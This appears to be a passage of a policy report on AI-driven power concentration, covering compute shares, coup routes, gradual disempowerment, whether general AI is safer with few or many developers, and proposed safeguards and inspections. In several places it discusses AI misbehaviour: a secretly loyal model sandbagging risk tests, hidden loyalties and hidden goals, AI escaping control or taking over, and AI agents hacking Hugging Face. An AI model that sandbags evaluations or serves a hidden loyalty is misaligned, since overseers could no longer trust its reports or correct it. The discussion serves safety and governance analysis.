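| AI can do nearly all AI research | some essential work still needs people |
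| research then becomes many times faster | experiments take too long or need too many chips |
| the leader stays ahead long enough to act | rivals steal its methods or make the same discoveries soon afterwards |
| better AI quickly brings physical or political power | weapons, robots and factories take years to build |
| the AI obeys the company's leaders | it follows the law instead, or pursues goals of its own |
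| the government doesn't intervene | officials notice in time and shut the company down |

Cotra doesn't discuss the limit on experiments, though it may be the argument's weakest point. Suppose a research project takes one week of thinking and three weeks of experiments. If AI thinks 50 times as fast as people but the experiments take as long as before, the project takes just over three weeks instead of four, so progress is only about 1.3 times as fast. AI might partly get around this limit by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones, but nobody knows how much that would help.

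If experiments do set the pace, a rapid takeover becomes less likely, but the largest fleet of chips becomes more valuable. OpenAI had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so at best it could have run one and a half times as many experiments of the same size. That would help it pull ahead over several years, but would not by itself turn a lead of a few months into overwhelming superiority. Anthropic would also have time to rent more chips.

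The small gap between rivals is less reassuring. It is good evidence against a monopoly at today's pace, but Cotra's argument requires a lead of only a few months. A rival would also speed up once it reached the same point, so the gap could close again if progress later slowed. The leader would have to act before then. Forethought's work-in-progress note *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists an outcome in which bottlenecks slow AI progress, competitors catch up, real-world effects arrive late and governments cope, so the leader never gets the chance to act.

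### Could a government stop a company in time?

A company could try to build its own military force even if no army had yet bought its AI. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its research, then replaces its other staff and raises trillions of dollars for factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of small drones to attack officials. In the past nobody could have hidden such a project, because it would have needed too many people.

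The obvious objection is that a government can seize data centres. The largest ones are easy to find and impossible to move, and soldiers could occupy them within hours. Colossus 2 has gas turbines nearby, so cutting it off from the electricity grid might not be enough, but a government could also stop the gas supply. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a government could order the owners to cut them off. It could also withhold new chips, but that would work much more slowly.

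These powers are useful only if officials know when to use them. Davidson and colleagues point out that competition cases often take years, that American law allows a monopoly if the company has not behaved anti-competitively, and that a chief executive could hide the company's size behind subsidiaries. They also worry that outsiders might not know how capable a company's internal models were. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks, but these might not reveal this either, because a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on the tests used to prepare them.

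A company might instead become richer than the state without breaking any law. Davidson and colleagues mention this route but don't examine it. By their figures, the world pays about $50 trillion a year for human labour, half of world output. A company whose AI earned a tenth of that would receive 5% of world output. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company today earns 1%, and no country earns more than a quarter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive about $123 billion a year from business customers, or 0.1% of world output. Unless these companies grew extraordinarily fast, governments would have years to respond.

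Seizing the data centres would stop a company but also give the head of government whatever AI the company had built. Linch, one of Cotra's readers, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The president and senior officials might then decide what the most capable models were trained to do and who could use them. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks, partly because it could put the best AI and most of the compute under one authority.

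### Why heads of government may be the larger risk

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), from Forethought's newsletter, a writer using the name nonplus gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

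The overall chance of this outcome is lower if those assumptions might be wrong. Suppose there is an 80% chance of superintelligence this century and, if it arrives, a 50% chance that researchers solve alignment. These are invented numbers, but with them the 23% becomes:

0.23 × 0.80 × 0.50 = about 9%

That leaves out takeovers with AI that only seems to obey. Davidson and colleagues think someone could stage a successful coup with such AI and then lose power to the AI.

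nonplus divides the risk among several routes:

- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. This is one of the two largest routes.
- The head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. This is the other.
- A company leader takes control. All routes of this kind add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total.

More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The estimate for company leaders is lower mainly because their own government could see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A head of government who works with the company removes that obstacle. The company has the models and chips, while the head of government has the police and army and can influence who gets permits, electricity and export licences.

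The numbers combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, so the author gives wide ranges. Small differences in judgement can have a large effect when a route requires several steps. If a route has four steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the route has a 6% chance. If each step has a 60% chance, the route has a 13% chance. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the 23% figure because it rests on an argument that readers can check.

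China's small share of the world's compute makes it hard for an autocracy to overtake the democracies soon. But the estimate covers the rest of the century, long enough for China to build its own chip industry or for someone to find a method that needs far less compute. China's government might also find it easier than a democracy would to combine its companies' chips. Fortunato (2026) writes in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* that Beijing has abolished the tension between public and private power.

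In Washington, by contrast, Fortunato sees "mutual capture", where the state depends on a handful of companies that answer to their shareholders, not to citizens. On 29 September 2026, AI executives and President Donald Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Two days later, Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, described the president and the industry as partners in an enormous bet, and said neither could deny responsibility if it goes wrong.

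This is evidence that a government and AI companies can become close enough to weaken oversight, but not that anyone in either group plans to seize power. A president who wanted to use AI against the constitution would probably also need the help of at least one AI company. Courts, Congress and the states could still resist, as long as human officials and soldiers enforced their decisions.

### A large share of compute is not yet political power

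Google owns more AI compute than any other company but still has to obey courts and regulators. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist, and argues that not every concentration of power is an extreme risk. By this definition, a company that can raise its prices has some power, but far less than one that can ignore an order to shut down.

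OpenAI had the largest share of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but that was only about 11%. Even a company with most of the world's chips could not use today's AI to take over a state, because it would still need people to do much of the work.

A coup would not necessarily be permanent, either. Davidson and colleagues fear it might be, because a new ruler could replace even close allies with loyal AI and make strikes useless. If it happened in the country with the most advanced AI, the ruler might then dominate the rest of the world. If it happened elsewhere, other countries could still resist, and the ruler would still need chips and spare parts from abroad.

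### How people could lose power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower danger in which nobody seizes power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, companies and governments will have reasons to employ fewer people, and those that refuse may lose out to competitors.

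A government that depends on income tax, for example, needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and willing to work. If most of its money came from taxing AI profits instead, it would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on revenue from oil or other resources often become less accountable. Revenue from data centres could have the same effect, especially in a country where a few companies own most of them.

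The resource curse isn't inevitable. Norway already had strong institutions when it became rich from oil, and it stayed a democracy. People could also vote to keep a share of AI's profits while they still had political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be hard, because companies that gained from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

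A coup is easier if one group has much better AI than everyone else, so spreading compute among many companies should make a coup harder. But gradual disempowerment could happen even if thousands of companies had equal compute, and fiercer competition might speed it up. A government would also have no clear moment to seize a data centre, since every company might be obeying the law.

Concern about either danger still rests mostly on argument. Coups and the resource curse have a long history, but no society has yet been able to do without most of its people's work. Gradual disempowerment requires fewer unusual events than a coup, since it needs neither a secret plan nor a large lead, but AI would have to replace people across most of society. That would take much longer than automating one company's research.

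### Altman's warning and its critics

Some leaders of AI companies say they also worry about concentrated control. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the podcaster David Senra that a handful of companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else without a say. Altman also worries that AI could escape human control, but he thinks this fear could also concentrate power by persuading people to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

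Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in…*, reads this as a thinly veiled attack on Dario Amodei, who is chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic and wants more government regulation. Wheatley also notes that OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, though it has released two smaller open-weight ones.

Other critics distrust such statements from the industry in general. The Hidden Forces podcast episode *Will AI Really Kill Us All?* discusses the danger that companies will use safety warnings to get rules that suit them. Creative Good's newsletter *The end of the world and our chance to stop it* (2026) attacks technology billionaires' manifestos, most recently Mark Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone*, as delusional and self-serving. The AI Now Institute accuses the industry's leaders of using AI to justify remaking society's economic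 and social foundations.

Altman had a commercial reason to criticise the regulation that Amodei favours, and Amodei's company might gain from some of the rules it proposes. These interests don't show whether either man's warning is right. The industry's response to a proposed limit on how much compute one company could use would be a fairer test of how seriously it takes the danger. Based on figures for the end of 2025, such a limit would restrict OpenAI before any of its rivals.

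## Is general AI safer in few hands or in many?

Researchers disagree about whether general AI would be safer with few developers or many. With fewer developers, there is less racing and thieves have fewer places to break into, but each developer has more unchecked power. Many developers can restrain one another, but there are more chances for an accident or deliberate misuse. The number of developers may matter less than the rules they work under.

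Some invented numbers show how the dangers change with the number of organisations. Suppose each organisation that has general AI has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it:

- 5 organisations: 1 − 0.999⁵ = 0.5% a year
- 1,000 organisations: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63% a year

Now suppose one developer tries to seize power, and each rival has a 50% chance of noticing and stopping it:

- 1 rival: the attempt has a 50% chance of success
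- 4 rivals: 0.5⁴ = 6%

On these numbers, five developers would be much safer than either two or a thousand. But the calculations assume the organisations are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures may happen together if important institutions rely on the same models. Four rivals that used the same AI to look for wrongdoing might all miss the same thing. The 0.1% would also rise if a close race left developers less time for safety.

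General AI could have few developers and many users. Three companies, for example, could sell it to billions of people and still monitor customers or cut them off. They would lose that control if they published the model or someone stole it.

### The case for few

An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that people could have made a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass and metal, and sooner or later people would have destroyed cities.

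His hypothesis is that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake.
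- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people.

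How well this argument fits general AI depends on how much compute general AI needs. If it takes 100,000 H100s, the chips are like enriched uranium, and governments can restrict them. If a gaming PC is enough, the chips are more like glass and batteries. For dangers of that kind, Bostrom considers making everyone wear a device that records video and sound all the time. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, the whole system would cost less than 1% of world output. He also considers a global authority that could overrule any state.

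Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he leaves most of the arguments against these measures for others to weigh. But he warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If people with a harmful ideology captured it, they might never let anyone try an alternative.

Too many owners could be dangerous even if every AI obeyed its owner. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a likely future in which a growing number of general AIs can improve themselves, because nobody has stopped others from building them. One reader replied that preventing this for the foreseeable future might be much easier than controlling the world forever. The reader also asked how good early systems would be at improving themselves. If they needed many chips for experiments, most owners' systems would improve slowly.

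### Should there be only one project?

A government could keep general AI in very few hands by merging its country's developers. The five largest developers, all American, used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. A single project with all that compute would have had three and a half times as much as OpenAI and more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why a single project might be safer. Western companies would no longer race one another, and a larger lead over China would let the United States slow down when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own developers or trying harder to steal the model. Pausing would also be politically difficult for a project created to beat China.

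The effect on security is unclear too. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to guard than several separate companies.

Forethought is more worried about concentrated power. A single project would have no rivals with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and it wouldn't need to sell its best AI to keep customers. It would probably also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. Lawmakers could impose checks on the project, but it might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

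Forethought concludes that one Western project would probably do more harm than good, though it is very unsure. It said that merging Western projects might not provoke much of a race if China lacked the compute to compete, and this doubt has become more serious since 2024 because China's share of the world's compute has fallen. The conclusion also reflects the researchers' view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thought the chance was much higher would have more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

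Several countries could also run a project together, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. In one note, Forethought argues that if whoever builds general AI first would become something like a world government, a coalition of democratic governments should lead the project, under temporary rules and with fixed voting shares. Forethought also argues that countries outside the coalition should receive major benefits and credible promises that it won't violate their sovereignty.

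Another possible model is Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Forethought uses it to illustrate how general AI could be treated as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon or a science project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. Sharing control would make it harder for one president to take over the project, but nobody has shown how to make a coalition that has the world's most powerful AI give up its temporary powers on time.

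### The case for many

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make attacks less harmful than watch everyone who might carry one out. He calls this approach d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, and it means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially those that don't depend on a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters slow the virus, and pocket testers warn people when it is nearby. The outbreak ends because 60% of people wear masks when warned and stay at home if infected.

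Buterin objects to central control because the people at the centre can cause the danger or make it worse. For example, he says the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI disaster, and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety laws.

The criticism he found most convincing was that better defences could take decades, while general AI might be only a few years away. In response, he suggests making people who use, offer or develop AI legally liable for the damage it causes. He would also hold owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to do serious harm, which would give them a reason to secure it.

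If that weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week, but home computers would be exempt. The permit would cover all the large chips at once, so the bodies couldn't shut down one company and spare another.

Such a pause would greatly slow research but might not prevent a large training run. A 99% cut in the January 2026 stock of 15 million H100e would leave 150,000. Anyone who could link them all could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days. The cut would therefore work much better if the remaining chips were scattered.

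Open-weight models spread control further, because their developers can't withdraw them or stop people from modifying them. This protects users from a company that raises its prices or cuts them off, but it also means nobody can recall a dangerous model. Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, who runs the company Extropic, discussed open source and concentrated power in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), and debated whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress.

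Some supporters of open weights have a financial interest in them. Platformer points out that the policies in Mark Zuckerberg's recent essay on AI closely match Meta's commercial interests. Legal protection for distillation, for instance, would let Meta train its models on the outputs of leading developers' models. Meta's financial interest is a reason to examine his proposals carefully, but it is not evidence that open weights are harmful.

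After a model is published, the owners of the most chips still have the most power, but a small group might need only a few copies to do serious harm.

### Would large developers protect everyone else?

Some people think general AI can spread safely as long as responsible developers have much more compute than reckless ones. The responsible developers would have smarter AI, which could detect and stop attacks. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* associates this idea of "good AI" stopping "bad AI" with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

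In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that general AI is safer in many hands. He argues that some harms depend on what an attacker's AI can do, not on how it compares with other AI. If a few AIs as good at science as John von Neumann could create and release a deadly virus, they could do so even if somebody else had a smarter AI.

Large organisations may also fail to use their advantage to protect people. Byrnes compares this to governments' failure to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though governments are powerful and employ many clever people. Large AI developers might likewise fail to coordinate, find attack easier than defence, or not try to protect people.

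The law could also limit defensive AIs. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a company would be liable for its defensive AI's actions, so the AI couldn't break the law to stop an attacker, for example by hacking into a suspect's computer.

Powerful AI is more likely to protect people from hacking than from disease. Software companies can use it to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers find them, and more compute lets them search more thoroughly. A developer with powerful AI might design a vaccine quickly, but factories would still have to make it and clinics would still have to give it to people.

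Large developers aren't always careful. OpenAI's agents carried out the hack of Hugging Face described earlier. A small group might also build general AI first. Byrnes points out that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a startup or university might discover a much more efficient method.

Large developers can probably delay the danger by guarding their models. But Byrnes expects stolen models to appear on the dark web eventually, and modifying one takes far less compute than training it. Developers could use the delay to help pay for the kinds of defences Buterin describes, such as better air filters and more secure software, which work no matter whose AI an attacker uses.

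### Should developers hurry before chips spread?

Some people argue that building general AI soon would be safer than building it later, when there will be more chips. They worry about a compute overhang, a stock of chips so large that a new algorithm could immediately run at great scale. If there are more chips and more people own them, general AI could disrupt the world faster, and governments would find it harder to coordinate. In 2023 Sam Altman said that shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination", partly for this reason.

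Byrnes replies that it is already too late. If 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough to run a general AI, the world has had plenty of chips for years. By early 2023, people had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards, apparently mostly for gaming PCs.

This reply depends on how much compute each copy needs. The table uses the January 2026 stock of 15 million H100e, an assumed 2.5-fold yearly growth in that stock, and the same useful speed per chip as before.

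| Compute per copy | Copies in January 2026 | Copies three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 36 million | 560 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 3.6 million | 56 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 36,000 | 560,000 |

If Byrnes is right about the compute, general AI could already run at enormous scale, so hurrying would achieve little. If each copy instead needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the extra three years matter more, and the overhang argument is stronger.

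Even then, hurrying would leave less time to make AI safe. It could also increase the number of chips, because developers trying to build general AI pay for many of the new ones.

### What could limit the power of a few developers?

One option is to keep several companies at the same level, so that none can dominate. Cotra thinks that a closer race would leave less time for safety, and that it would be hard to keep the companies level. She is more interested in two other rules.

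One of her rules would require companies to sell access to any model they use internally. Customers, rivals and governments could then use the same AI as the leading company's own researchers. But the buyers could include criminals, and the leading company would still have more compute to run the model. It could also charge so much that hardly anyone bought access.

Forethought suggests requiring cheap access to models nearly as good as the leader's best. It also suggests making the leader sell rival developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more FLOP. The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of the lead this would allow:

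- the leader's advantage: 0.168 × ln(10) = 0.39 units
- recent progress by the best models: 0.55 units a year
- lead: about eight months

That might be short enough at today's pace, but not if AI made research much faster. Each sale would also create another copy for thieves to steal.

Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for a chief executive to secretly change that training. The rule would move power from company leaders to lawmakers and courts, so it would offer little protection against a head of government who controlled both. Davidson and colleagues add that laws can be ambiguous, and that some dangerous acts, such as giving an AI a hidden loyalty, may not be illegal.

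Their own safeguards would divide power among more people, both inside and outside AI companies:

- Different teams would write a model's rules, prepare its training data and train it, so no single team could easily add a hidden loyalty.
- Developers would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that people could detect later changes.
- Armies would use AI from several independent developers, and no one person could command enough of it to stage a coup.
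- Developers would share planning abilities widely but give hacking abilities to defenders first. Several government bodies would oversee weapons development.

Sharing abilities selectively avoids the main danger of selling every internal model to anyone. But a leader who already had enough power could remove the safeguards, and an army's suppliers might all depend on the same developer's AI. Davidson and colleagues still expect the safeguards to prevent many coups, because some people would seize power only if it were easy.

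Some safeguards could also make an AI takeover more likely. In a discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, one participant considered the view that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. On that view, cutting the chance of a human takeover by five percentage points would not be worthwhile if it raised the chance of an AI takeover by more than half a point. Audits for hidden loyalties could reduce both risks.

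Governments could also own the compute together. Forethought describes a central project limited to pretraining models and testing their safety. It would then share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The companies would compete for customers, but the governments would decide what the most capable models were like. To match OpenAI's planned spending for 2026, the governments would need about $50 billion a year. If they disagreed, the country that hosted the chips could have more power than its votes alone would give it.

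Several developers could instead keep building AI under common rules. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay that calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Under this proposal, companies in several countries would develop more powerful AI slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, said they should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

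This plan would preserve competition while giving governments and outside experts more influence. It could fail if a country cheated or the companies persuaded officials to weaken the rules. Openness about methods would also help small groups catch up.

### What would outsiders need to check?

Each arrangement needs outside checks, but the inspectors would need different kinds of access:

| Arrangement | What inspectors must establish | What they need to see |
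|---|---|---|
| Sell any model used internally | The company isn't secretly using a better one | Records of every model on its chips, and tests comparing internal models with those on sale |
| Train models to obey the law | Nobody has given the model another loyalty | The model, its training data and code, and records of changes |
| Safeguards against coups | No small group can get around the controls | Security systems, records of who used how much compute, and results of attempts to break the controls |
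| Shared public compute | No member is misusing the chips or running a secret project | Records from the shared site, and chip counts and inspections in member countries |
| Several developers under common rules | No developer is exceeding the agreed limits | Chip counts, training records and test results in every participating country |

Chip counts would help most with the last two arrangements, but they would reveal little about what a model had learned to obey. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden goal. Teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not.

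Inspectors would also need enough expertise and good enough AI to understand what they saw. If there were only one advanced project, it might be the only organisation able to detect a hidden loyalty in its own models. Keeping at least a few independent developers near the frontier would let governments consult someone other than the developer being inspected.
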